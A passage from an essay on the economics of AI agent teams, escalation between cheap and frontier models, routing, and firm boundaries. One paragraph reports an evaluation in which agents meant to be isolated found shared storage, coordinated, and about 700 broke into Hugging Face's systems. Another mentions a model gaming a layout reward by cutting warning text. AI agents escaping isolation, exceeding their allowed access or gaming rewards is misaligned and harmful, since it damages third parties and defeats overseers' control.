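Those rates include tasks that a single agent would also have failed. Single agents in the Google experiments failed 53% of the time, though on different tasks. Cemri and colleagues also published in early 2025, so the rates describe models several generations older than today's. Their list of failures is less dated, since the AppSci-Bench agent that omitted a field name in 2026 made the same kind of mistake.

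Imas and colleagues also repeat the finding of Kim and colleagues that agents without a coordinator amplify errors up to 17.2 times. Kim and colleagues estimated this figure from the logs of each run. It measures the extra work caused by failures between agents, not the number of wrong answers. The figure for centralized teams was 4.4. The effect on results was much smaller. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. In the regression, this measure was not by itself a significant predictor of the teams' scores.

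Independent teams did badly partly because the experiment defined them as only joining their answers together at the end, with no step to discard wrong ones. The design ruled out voting, a simple improvement in which the team takes the most common answer. Kim and colleagues note that voting has helped on tasks a model answers in one go, such as writing a short function.

A coordinator's checks reduced mistakes. Single agents left out something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for centralized teams. But more communication also caused new failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These affected 1.8% of cases in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules about which agents could communicate with each other.

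Messages between agents can also spread a mistake through a whole group. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They posted some 70,000 messages, based partly on false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them. About 700 of the agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat the episode as a breakdown of coordination, because the agents did not stick to their assigned tasks. Clark cites it as evidence that agents can do things together that they couldn't do separately. Both are right, because the agents cooperated effectively on a task nobody had assigned them.

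### Teams of thousands

Agent teams get their strongest results on jobs with many steps that can run at the same time. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates such jobs as networks of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. Whenever an agent runs out of steps it can do, a coordinator starts a new agent on a step that is ready.

In any such network, the longest chain of dependent steps sets a minimum time. If translating, checking and laying out the manual take an hour each per language, ten languages require 30 hours of work, but the longest chain takes only three. Ten agents could finish in three hours, and thirty would be no faster. Crafting a wall in Minecraft is one short chain, so extra agents have nothing to do in parallel.

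Chai scores each simulated run in two ways, by the share of steps completed and by the best result among them. The share of steps completed is the right measure for a manual in several languages or a code audit, because a missing language or an unread file is a failure. A search for a mathematical proof needs only one successful line of attack, so a large team can succeed even if most of its members fail.

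In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to prove that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity (a point where the solution breaks down) in finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid. According to Sunehag's *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours.

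That comes to about 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. A single agent writing at the same speed would need a hundred years to produce as much text, but it might not need to write that much, because a team repeats some of its own work. Ord's rule with λ = 0.5 implies that one agent could do the job with a hundredth of the tokens, in about a year. With λ = 0.7 it would take more than six years. These figures extrapolate the rule far beyond teams of four, and they assume that one agent could keep a year of mathematical work organized.

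Each agent in this run wrote thousands of times as much as the 4,800 tokens that a whole team shared in the Google experiments. The losses those experiments found from splitting a small budget are therefore weak evidence about teams on this scale. Unlike the planning tasks, the OpenAI job also let agents pursue many approaches at once, and its finished proof came with a version in Lean, so nobody had to rely on the agents' own agreement that it was correct.

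The contribution of cooperation itself is less clear. Imas and colleagues cite an interview in which Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and gave most of the credit to single agents that can work on a problem for longer. Sunehag argues that a team can outperform each of its members and still need more total work than a single system with the same combined resources, because the team also has to organize itself. A coordinator that tracks the state of the whole project and directs the workers can avoid some of this extra work.

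Better training could reduce it further. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025), Epoch AI observed that many agent teams relied on elaborate prompts, and predicted that developers would instead train models to cooperate. A year later, the OpenAI researchers cited by Imas and colleagues said this was still difficult, because agents trained together easily settle into working separately. If developers solve that problem and raise λ to 0.9, sixteen agents will need about a third more tokens than one and could finish in a twelfth of the time.

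## Cheap specialists backed by a costly generalist

Copies of one model all cost the same to run, but companies can also combine models whose prices differ by a factor of twenty or more and use the cheap one first. *Escalation* means passing only the problems that the cheap worker or model cannot solve to a more expensive one. Firms organized people this way long before AI, and economists have modeled why.

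### Workers, experts and exceptions

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano argued that organizations should use knowledge through a hierarchy when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem. Workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the others to experts, who deal only with what is rare or difficult. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who said of his job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

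Ide and Talamàs use a simple version of Garicano's model. Each worker takes on one problem per period and solves a share z of them. Each request for help takes up a fraction h of the expert's period, whether or not the expert knows the answer. The number of workers one expert can support is

**n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z)).**

If answering a request takes an expert a tenth of a period and workers solve 80% of problems themselves, one expert can support 50 workers. If workers solve 95%, one expert can support 200. The expert answers ten requests per period in both cases, but with better workers those requests come from more people. Suppose the expert can solve 99% of all problems. At the 80% rate, 50 workers solve 40 of their 50 problems alone and 49.5 with the expert's help. The expert adds 9.5 solutions per period by helping, compared with 0.99 by working alone.

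The formula applies directly when the workers are AI tools and the expert is a person. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each page a tool flags can keep up with 50 pages an hour if the tool flags one in five, and 200 if it flags one in twenty. When the expert is also an AI model, the limit is money rather than the expert's time, because the company can run another copy.

### What escalation costs

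Suppose a call to a cheap model costs 1 cent, checking its answer costs half a cent, and a call to a frontier model (one of the strongest available) costs 20 cents. If the cheap model succeeds 80% of the time and the frontier model handles the rest, the average task costs 1.5 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.5 cents, compared with 20 for using the frontier model every time. Counting the full 20 cents for each task passed on is realistic because, in tests by Ganz and colleagues, Claude Opus did better and cost less when it started afresh.

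Escalation breaks even when the cheap model succeeds 1.5 ÷ 20 = 7.5% of the time, so a model that fails nine times out of ten would still be worth trying first. This is Babbage's principle of paying for skill only where a step needs it. The saving depends on the price gap. At 80% success, the cheap model has to cost less than 15.5 cents for escalation to save money. Ide and Talamàs reach the same conclusion for a whole economy, where weaker models remain in use only if they need much less computation than the best one.

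All of this assumes that the check catches every wrong answer. If it misses 40% of them, the average cost falls to 3.9 cents because fewer tasks reach the frontier model, but 8% of all answers are wrong without anyone noticing. For the manual's 2,000 calls, one per page in each language, a perfect check cuts the bill from $400 to $110, while the poor check cuts it to $78 but leaves 160 faulty pages.

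How good the cheap model has to be then depends on what a missed error costs. With a check that misses 40% of wrong answers, and a frontier model that is always right, the break-even points are:

| Cost of one undetected error | Success rate the cheap model needs |
|---|---|
| $1 | 64% |
| $2 | 80% |
| $10 | 96% |

Sorting customer emails might belong in the first row. A wrong torque figure in a printed manual costs far more than $10, so escalation with this check would be a bad idea for manuals even if the cheap model were very good.

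Checks can also reject correct work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small models can find the vast majority of errors in proofs, but that the prompts that made them good at this also led them to reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A check with that false alarm rate would send half of the tasks in the example to the frontier model and raise the average cost from 5.5 to 11.5 cents.

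### How often checks fail

In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models solve mathematics problems with known answers, then had an OpenAI model judge the solutions without seeing those answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on easier problems, the share of wrong answers that the judge missed rose from 12% for the smallest model to 55% for one almost thirty times as large. Better models make subtler mistakes, but they also make fewer, so a higher share doesn't necessarily mean that more errors reach the user.

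On harder problems, one model was wrong 39% of the time. As a checker, GPT-4o-mini missed 42% of those errors, which would leave about 16% of all answers wrong and accepted. The stronger GPT-4.1 missed only about 5%, but it rejected 46% of all answers, including roughly one in seven of the correct ones. At the prices above, escalating 46% of tasks costs an average of 9.2 cents per task, so the company still saves money if the better check costs less than 9.8 cents. Rajput and colleagues' conclusion that a good check cancels the savings from escalation therefore seems too pessimistic.

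Their other result is more worrying for a company that wants its narrow tool to learn from the cases it passes on. They fine-tuned the small models on the stronger model's corrections, and the small models got worse. In one run, the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the rate estimated from the judge's verdicts stayed near 3%. These were single runs with models that are now old, and training only on the hardest cases may have caused the decline. But any company that measures quality with the same check it uses to decide what to escalate won't count the errors that check misses. It needs to regrade some of the accepted answers another way. Having the frontier model redo 5% of them would add less than a cent per task in the example, and people could grade a smaller sample.

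Repeating the check doesn't solve this either. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when the text appeared to come from elsewhere. If a cheap model is right 80% of the time and a quarter of its errors always get past the checker, at most 80 of every 85 accepted answers (94%) are right, however many times the check runs.

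*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (October 2026) compares two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that outputs a verdict with a probability instead of writing text. The models judged whether source documents supported 495 claims that people had labeled. When jev-1.13.0 kept the verdicts it was confident about and passed the rest to GPT-6 Astra (about a third of the claims, judging by the cost), the two together were right 74.1% of the time at $2.92 per thousand claims. GPT-6 Astra alone was right 73.8% of the time at $8.93.

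The equal accuracy is weak evidence for the arrangement, because the cheap model alone was already statistically tied with GPT-6 Astra at 1/187 of the cost. The test was also too small to show that passing on the uncertain claims works better than passing on random ones. The arrangement approved 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and this is the error that matters most to a company that runs the check to keep false claims out.

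### Choosing a model before the attempt

A *router* avoids the failed first attempt by predicting which model should get each request. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. In one part of the test, the routers chose among 20 small models of similar size. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| Way of choosing | Average accuracy |
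|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| Always the best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, picked in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A correct model for each question, whenever there is one | 91.6% |

The small models have different strengths, so perfect routing would gain more than 20 points. The routers gained about four. Li and colleagues suspect that the routers mostly learned to tell mathematics from code and pick the better model for each. This sorting is useful, and a company could do it with a short list of rules.

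With large models, routing mainly saved money. The best routers matched GPT-5's accuracy for up to 31.7% less money, but several did no better than GPT-5 at any price. The commercial service OpenRouter scored 24.7% below GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, tested 21 methods on five benchmarks and found much the same. The five best differed by 0.22 percentage points on average, and even the best setups trailed a perfect router by 10.6 to 29.4 points. On the one benchmark where Lu and colleagues checked, little of the perfect router's accuracy came from one of many models guessing right by chance. When they sampled ten answers from each model and counted the majority result, its accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Ten times as much training data, together with other improvements, raised the routers' accuracy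 by 1.24 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router needs to see part of a model's attempt, which would make routing more like escalation.

*Scrouting* (2026) describes something close to this for repairing software. A small model first searches the code and writes down what it finds, and a router uses that search to choose one of four stronger models for the repair. The system solved 159 of 266 tasks at $0.23 per solved task, while the best single model solved 158 at $1.27. The study also reviewed published results on three benchmarks. The stronger models solved most of the tasks that the weaker ones solved, so no router reliably beat the strongest model on quality.

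Garicano's model assumes this nesting, with experts able to solve everything workers can. Where it holds, cheap models can save money but not improve the answers. A portfolio of models with different strengths, like the 20 small ones, could in principle also give better answers, but routers have so far captured little of that gain.

### Expensive planners and cheap workers

Cursor reversed the order and had the expensive model go first. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the company had teams of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents worked from the 835-page manual, without the source code, the original program or internet access. Cursor then graded the result on a test suite of millions of database queries that the agents did not know about.

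Cursor tried four mixes of models. In two of them, one model (GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5) did everything. In the others, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5 planned and Composer 2.5, a cheaper model, wrote the code. After four hours the programs passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and all four eventually passed 100%. Lin gives a breakdown of costs for the cheapest and the most expensive run:

| Planner | Worker | Workers' cost | Remaining cost, mostly planning | Total |
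|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $9,373 | $1,192 | $10,565 |
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $411 | $928 | $1,339 |

Planning cost about the same in both, so almost all of the difference came from the workers. Lin's explanation is that only a few parts of a large job need the strongest model, mainly dividing up the work at the start and making design decisions, and that a cheaper model can follow detailed instructions.

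A stronger planner did not always save money. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 but wrote so much less that its planning bill was slightly lower. But its workers used several times as many tokens, so the whole run cost substantially more. The software that coordinates the agents also made a large difference. The Grok 4.5 team produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits with Cursor's older version before Cursor paused the run in the second hour, but fewer than a thousand in four hours with the new one.

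Cursor was testing its own product, and the experiment did not include the same planner with expensive workers, graded in the same way, so it can't isolate the effect of cheap workers. Cursor did run Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own, but it graded those runs only informally. SQLite is also unusually easy to specify and grade. Few companies have 835 pages that describe exactly what they want and millions of questions with known answers, and the models had probably seen SQLite's public source code in training. On a vaguer job, the planner would have to do more of the work, and it would be harder to be sure that the cheap version was as good.

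*Delegent* (November 2026) offers some support from other tasks. It reports that a frontier model that hands parts of coding and search tasks to cheaper models costs less than the frontier model alone and performs no worse.

### When AI takes the worker's or the expert's place

Ide and Talamàs add AI to Garicano's hierarchy. People in their model differ in knowledge, while all AI agents know the same amount. A firm can use AI agents as workers under a human expert, or one AI agent as the expert for human workers. It never uses AI in both roles, because a second copy would get stuck on the same problems. The blind spots Tsui measured suggest that this assumption about copies is roughly right for checking, although real models sometimes succeed on a second try.

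The 2024 version of the paper calculates the effect on firms. Ide and Talamàs assume a population of 100 million whose knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and they assume that each request for help takes half of an expert's period. Without AI, there are 23.6 million firms with an expert, and the span formula gives at most about 8.5 workers per expert.

When AI agents that solve 42.5% of problems, about as many as an ordinary worker, enter the model, they take over routine work, with help from the most knowledgeable experts. The best human workers become experts too, but they know less than existing experts and mainly help the people who remain workers. The number of firms with an expert doubles to 46.7 million. The largest teams shrink to about 3.5 workers, because the AI agents solve fewer problems on their own than the best human workers did.

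If the AI agents solve 85% of problems, they also take the expert's place for the least knowledgeable workers, and the weakest human experts go back to routine work. The largest teams then consist of one very knowledgeable person with about 13 AI workers. Ide and Talamàs connect these teams to "superstar" firms, which sell a great deal with few employees. If AI can give advice but cannot work alone, such firms don't appear, AI always competes with the experts, and people move into routine work.

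The direction of these results is more believable than the numbers. The model assumes that helping an AI worker takes as long as helping a person, and that an AI worker can detect when it needs help. It also ranks everyone on a single scale of knowledge, which leaves out specialists in different fields. The supporting evidence is thin. Ide and Talamàs cite a fall in advertisements for low-level office jobs and a rise in those for executives after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. This fits AI taking the worker's place, but much else changed in the economy at that time.

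### Who decides what to pass on

A person who cannot solve a problem usually notices, but a translation tool that gets a torque setting wrong produces a fluent Finnish page with no sign that an expert should check it. Someone else has to judge the page, and they need to know more than Finnish, because the error may be visible only to a reader who knows which bolt the sentence is about.

A portfolio built on escalation needs a generalist to plan the work, check it or take over the hard cases. This fits Drexler's remark that generality becomes a specialized role. The generalist may be the largest expense even if it does little of the work. In Cursor's cheapest run, Opus 4.8 wrote a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two thirds of the cost.

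The machine maker could use that breadth before any translation starts. Suppose a tenth of the pages contain warnings or settings that could hurt someone if they were wrong. Sending those 200 pages straight to the frontier model costs $40, and escalating the other 1,800 with the poor check costs about $70. The total is about what escalation with a perfect check would cost, and the remaining errors are on pages where they matter less. The person or model choosing the 200 pages needs to understand the machine but doesn't need to know Finnish.

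## Contracts, ownership and conflicting interests

A company that tries a cheap model first and keeps a stronger one in reserve needs both to be available at predictable prices. If it runs the models itself, it can arrange this with a few lines of code. If other firms own them, it has to reach agreements with people who have their own interests. For almost ninety years, economists have studied when such agreements cost less than ownership. They had printers, factories and sales staff in mind, and some of their reasons are weaker when a supplier's workers are copies of a model.

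### Coase's boundary

Coase expected a firm to grow until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or organizing it in another firm. Growth stops because, as managers take on more, each extra task costs more to organize and they more often put people and machines to the wrong use. Coase thought firms reach this limit sooner when their tasks differ, are far apart or face frequent price changes.

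The comparison also depends on how well the supplier runs its own work. Suppose a translation service produces a page for €7, and finding the service, agreeing on terms and checking the page cost the machine maker another €2. The machine maker should take over the work only if it can do it for less than €9. A supplier can therefore keep the business as long as its advantage over the customer is larger than the cost of dealing with it.

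Coase described an agreement under which a worker follows directions within limits. It suits services better than goods, because someone who wants a service over a long period usually can't say in advance exactly what they will need, while a buyer of goods can state the main features at the start. Coase called the relationship a firm when the buyer directs the work in this way.

Paying a service for each translated page is close to buying goods. Subscribing to a general agent is closer to hiring somebody, because the company pays a fee and then tells the agent what to do each day, within the provider's usage rules. By Coase's test, the work has moved inside the firm, even though the company owns neither the model nor the computers it runs on. The same agreement also covers later tasks, such as training videos, which adds to the general agent's advantage in contracting costs.

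### Tools that fit only one customer

Coase did not say which purchases are expensive to arrange. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, described a transaction by how uncertain it is, how often it recurs and how much value the two sides' investments in it would lose outside their relationship. Economists call this last property *asset specificity*. When nothing about a product is specific, an unhappy buyer can go to another seller and the seller can find another buyer, so neither has much power over the other.

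Suppose a provider tunes a translation tool on the machine maker's approved manuals so that it uses the company's names for every valve and bracket. Tuning costs the provider €40,000, and running the tool costs €10,000 a year. The two agree on €35,000 a year for two years, which would give the provider a profit of €10,000. Once the tool is ready, the machine maker complains about the quality and offers €15,000 a year instead. No other customer wants a tool tuned to these names. The provider accepts the lower price because it would then lose €30,000 overall, whereas walking away would lose it the full €40,000.

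Economists call this *hold-up*. A provider that expects it will not tune the tool, although both sides would gain if it did. The customer can also be held up. If the machine maker paid for the tuning and would have to pay another €40,000 to replace the tool, the provider can raise the price by almost €20,000 a year before the machine maker is better off leaving.

A detailed contract offers only limited protection. Williamson thought that all complicated contracts are *incomplete*, meaning that they cannot say in advance what each side must do in every situation. Nobody can foresee every event, and the right response to many events becomes clear only when they happen. Some people will also use the gaps dishonestly, as the machine maker did with its complaint about quality. Williamson described three responses: give up the deal, bring the work inside the firm, or keep trading and appoint an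 arbitrator. An arbitrator can interrupt a witness and ask both sides to explain a technical point, which a court can't easily do.

*Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's Nobel lecture (2009), explains the choice between contracts and ownership in terms of adaptation. Simple market contracts usually work well for generic products. Ownership gains the advantage as the two sides come to depend on each other and something happens that the contract did not cover. For example, the new Machinery Regulation might force the machine maker to rewrite its warnings in ten languages. If the company owns its tool, it can change the instructions itself, but if it rents the only tool trained on its part names, it has to ask the vendor what the change will cost.

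AI reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The machine maker can insist on keeping its approved translations and the small file of weight changes that a method like LoRA produces. If it could then rebuild the tool with another provider for €4,000, the current provider could raise the price by only about €2,000 a year. A general agent that works from skill folders gives its provider even less leverage, because another company's agent can read the same instructions.

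The asset that ties a customer to its supplier may instead be a year of corrections stored on the supplier's computers. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents that users bring from site to site with "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. Bowling-shoe agents have better access to the platform's data, but customers can't take them elsewhere, and the platform may design them to steer customers toward its own products.

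### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Williamson's account raises the question of why buying a supplier should help, since its owner becomes an employee who is just as self-interested as before. Grossman and Hart (1986) asked this in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, and also asked why one firm doesn't own everything. A buyer could make the old owner the manager of a subsidiary, keep the old prices between the two businesses and pay the manager the subsidiary's profit. Nothing would change, except that the buyer could step in whenever that was useful. By this reasoning, a merger could never do harm.

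Their answer starts from *residual rights of control*, the owner's right to make any decision about an asset that a contract hasn't given to someone else. Suppose a publisher orders copies from a printer and then learns that a further run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a further run, the printer decides whether to print it, because the printer owns the press. If the publisher buys the press, it gains that right and the printer loses it. The publisher can't promise to use the right only when that helps, because nobody can write down in advance what such a promise would cover.

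In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers sign a contract and then invest effort and knowledge that no court could verify. Later they bargain over whatever the contract left open. Nothing impedes this bargaining, so they always end up using the assets well. But ownership affects how they divide the gain, and a manager who expects to lose part of the return invests less. Oliver Hart and John Moore later extended the theory to larger groups of people and assets.

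Who owns a tool affects who will invest in it. For example, the machine maker could spend €30,000 on a glossary that would add €56,000 to the tool's value for its manuals. The supplier's engineers could spend €20,000 on an improvement worth €36,000, which they could sell to any customer if they had the tool. Whoever lacks the tool has to bargain with its owner and gets only half of the added value, which is less than the investment costs.

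| Owner of the tool | Glossary (cost €30,000) | Improvement (cost €20,000) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine maker | Company gets €56,000 and invests | Engineers would get €18,000 and don't invest | €26,000 |
| Supplier | Company would get €28,000 and doesn't invest | Supplier gets €36,000 and invests | €16,000 |

The machine maker should own the tool, because its investment matters more. But each ownership arrangement loses one of the investments, which together would have brought €42,000.

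Unlike a printing press, a model is a file, so the machine maker and the supplier can each own a copy. The machine maker then keeps the full return on its glossary, the supplier sells its improvement to other customers, and both invest. The supplier will agree only if it can stop the machine maker from passing the file on, which takes another contract. This obstacle disappears with an open model, because anyone may already use and change their own copy.

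If AI agents do the engineering, ownership by the user becomes even more attractive. In the first row of the table, the engineers put in less effort because they expect only half of the return. An agent that does not bargain for a share would make the improvement when the machine maker asked for it. Less effort would then be lost through ownership, which weakens Grossman and Hart's main reason for keeping firms separate.

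When a company rents a service, the provider keeps the residual rights. Suppose the machine maker has checked 500 safety warnings with one version of a general agent. If the contract doesn't cover versions, the provider may replace that version next month, and the machine maker would have to check the warnings again. If it ran its own copy, it could decide when to change versions. This right is worth most where testing is expensive, so the machine maker might own the tool for warnings and rent the one that writes product announcements.

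### Paying only for what one can measure

A contract can also do harm by specifying the wrong thing precisely. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests do not measure.

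For a worker whose output the employer measures with a single, imperfect number, the joint gain of the two is

**B − C − ½rα²σ².**

B is the benefit of the work, and C is the worker's cost of effort. The pay per unit of measured output is α, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and r is the worker's aversion to risk. The last term is the cost of letting the worker's income depend on luck, so incentives should be weaker when the measure is less reliable. When several tasks compete for the worker's attention, paying more for one draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if an employer can't measure one task, the best contract may be a fixed wage, even if the other tasks are easy to measure.

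Suppose a supplier's engineers have 100 hours to spend on a machine maker's translation tool. An hour spent on speed is worth €40 to the machine maker, and an hour spent on the wording of warnings is worth €100. If the contract pays by the page, the engineers spend all 100 hours on speed and the machine maker gets €4,000. If a fixed fee leads them to divide their time equally, the machine maker gets €7,000.

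Firms may also employ people because part of their work is hard to measure, a reason that doesn't depend on specific investments. A freelance writer may be paid by the word, while a staff reporter on the same newspaper gets a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of the electronics industry, where firms were more likely to employ their own salespeople if part of the salespeople's performance was hard to measure. An employer can also forbid staff to sell other companies' products on the side, which protects the unmeasured work without paying for it.

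A model has no income to worry about, so the risk term disappears, but the measurement problem remains. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that rewards can misdirect even a worker who doesn't mind risk, if nobody can observe the real benefit well enough. Developers who train a model with rewards face the same problem. The model can look better on the measure used in training than it does to professional translators, as with Google's small translation model. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare specifying a reward to writing an incomplete contract, because designers can't spell out what they want in every situation. Owning the tool doesn't help, because an in-house team that trains on a poor measure gets the same result as a supplier paid by that measure.

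Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on job design may be more useful here. They conclude that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, even if the two workers are identical. For the manual, a script can check whether text fits its box and every drawing is present, so a layout tool can learn from that score with little risk. Nobody has a reliable score for whether a Finnish mechanic will understand a warning. A model trained on both jobs, with a reward only for layout, may learn to cut words from a warning to make it fit. This is a reason to use a narrow tool even where a general agent has the same skill.

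### When both costs fall

AI can lower both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of buying it on the market. Coase wrote in a footnote that most inventions change both costs, and that the telephone would make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using the market more than the cost of organizing.

Suppose the machine maker spends €10 a page organizing translation in-house and would spend €12 a page arranging to buy it, while the translating itself costs the same either way.

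| Effect of AI | In-house | Buying | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €10.00 | €12.00 | In-house |
| In-house cost falls 50%, buying cost 80% | €5.00 | €2.40 | Buying |
| In-house cost falls 80%, buying cost 50% | €2.00 | €6.00 | In-house |
| Both fall 80% | €2.00 | €2.40 | In-house |

If the in-house cost halves, the cost of buying has to fall by more than 58% before the company should buy. Equal percentage cuts leave the choice unchanged, but cuts of 80% shrink the difference from €2 to 40 cents, so other costs can now decide the choice. If an outside service can translate a page for €1 less, the company should still do the work itself at the old costs (€10 against €11) but should buy after the cuts (€2.00 against €1.40). When coordination is cheap both in-house and outside, the work therefore goes to whoever is better at it, which depends mostly on gains from specialization and scale.

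Researchers disagree about which row of the table to expect. Shahidi and colleagues argue that most of the cost of buying pays for office work, much of which agents can do at very low marginal cost. The "Coasean singularity" in their title is the idea that these costs could almost vanish. They expect large shifts in what firms make and buy, but don't consider how AI changes the cost of production. Easier bargaining can also backfire. Some employers now receive several times as many job applications as before because applying has become easier. Contrary to many economists' predictions, the internet did not end price differences between shops, partly because sellers found ways to make prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an empirical question.

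Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict that many large firms will break up into small specialized suppliers. Their argument starts with the cost of connecting software. A company that connects each of 20 tools directly to every other has to maintain 190 connections. With one shared protocol it needs 20, and adding another tool takes one more connection instead of 20. They also expect outside specialists to gain in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as medicine and law, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients.

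Klein and Wieczorek disclose that they have a stake in this future, since they founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for agents in businesses. Their conditions are that checking a job must not become much harder as more suppliers take part, and that no company may control the shared protocol and charge others to use it. They concede that automatic monitoring and reporting would, by themselves, support larger firms. Their count of connections does not favor small firms either, since a large company can use the same protocol between its own departments.

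Hadfield and Koh ask whether firms might grow instead. They argue that the limits on the size of human firms seem to come from people, who can pass on only part of what they know and mostly would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can try to train them not to shirk. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organizational costs, together with skills that carry over between industries, cause a sudden switch from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate everywhere. They present this as a possibility for economists to study and add that nobody can yet be sure what an agent is really optimizing.

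Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use Grossman and Hart's theory to make the case for larger firms. In their example, the manager of a chain's local café knows what the neighborhood likes, and nobody can transfer that knowledge to headquarters. If the manager also owns the ovens, she has more reason to learn, because she can still use what she knows if negotiations with the chain fail. Once AI turns sales records and habits into data that headquarters can copy, the chain can own both the knowledge and the ovens, and plan all the cafés together.

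They also model how much a head office can process. With N local managers, of whom it can follow K at once, central ownership is certain to be better if

**λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).**

λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on an investment, and α is the share of that return a manager could earn alone. Suppose there are eleven cafés and α is 0.25. If head office can follow only five of them, central ownership is guaranteed to be better only when λ exceeds 2.86, meaning that coordination almost triples the return. If AI lets head office follow all eleven, a λ of 1.3 is enough. Central ownership can also be better below these values.

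Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mostly cite evidence about older technology. In American retail, the share of sales and jobs in single-shop businesses fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007, while chains like Walmart linked their stores to headquarters by satellite. They also list reasons decisions might stay local: rare situations with little data, delays in communication, laws that require a human decision, and contracts that remain incomplete even between machines. They note that knowledge can move outward too. A small café could run a model that contains what only a chain's head office used to know, and would then need the chain less.

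Private data gives firms a further reason to keep work in-house. An insurer that lets an outside provider train on its claims data may help build a tool that its competitors can buy. It can forbid this by contract, but it can't easily check whether the provider complies. It can also run an open model on its own computers, if that model is good enough. The reason to keep work in-house grows stronger as a company's records become more valuable for AI. Two companies that want to learn from each other's records may find a merger safer than a contract.

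Nobody has measured which of the two costs is falling faster, and the answer probably differs between tasks. Translating ordinary text is easy to specify and test, and many firms offer it, so lower market costs should move more of it outside the firm. Pricing insurance from decades of private claims is hard to specify and test, and few firms offer it, so agents that make the work easier to organize should keep it inside.

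### Copies with a common goal

The arguments for larger firms rely on AI workers having no private interests. Wei Dai made an early version of this argument in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do whatever a person can. Dai argued that human companies stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people, and that most of these costs come from people wanting different things. Managers have to monitor staff, staff hide information, and everyone spends effort on looking good. If all the workers were copies of one AI that tried to do what the chief executive wants, nearly all of these costs would disappear, and companies could grow much larger.

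A larger company that owns its tools would also avoid paying another firm's markup on them. Suppose a tool costs €20 per customer to supply, and a service based on it would have 100 customers if it were free and lose one for every euro added to its price. A company that owns both charges €60, serves 40 customers and earns €1,600. If two separate monopolies own them, the tool's owner charges the service's owner €60 per customer, the service's owner adds €20, and only 20 customers pay the €80. The two companies together earn €1,200. A contract with a fixed fee could avoid this, but the companies would have to negotiate it. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, asks why a company would pay another firm's markup at all if it could copy the workers it needs.

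Rohin Shah replied in the comments on Dai's post that other coordination costs would remain. When he worked at large companies, his trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complicated to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from his employer. Dai suggested calling these "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences" and answered with Robin Hanson's idea of running each division like a separate company, with the chief executive only looking for the rare occasions when divisions gain from cooperating. Dai thought a merged company could then never do worse than separate ones.

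Shah objected that a division could become the only supplier inside the company, so nobody could tell whether it was any good. Dai thought separate accounts would reveal this, but conceded it might be hard to judge how much the rest of the company depends on a division that loses money. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicts of interest cost companies more than anything else does. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

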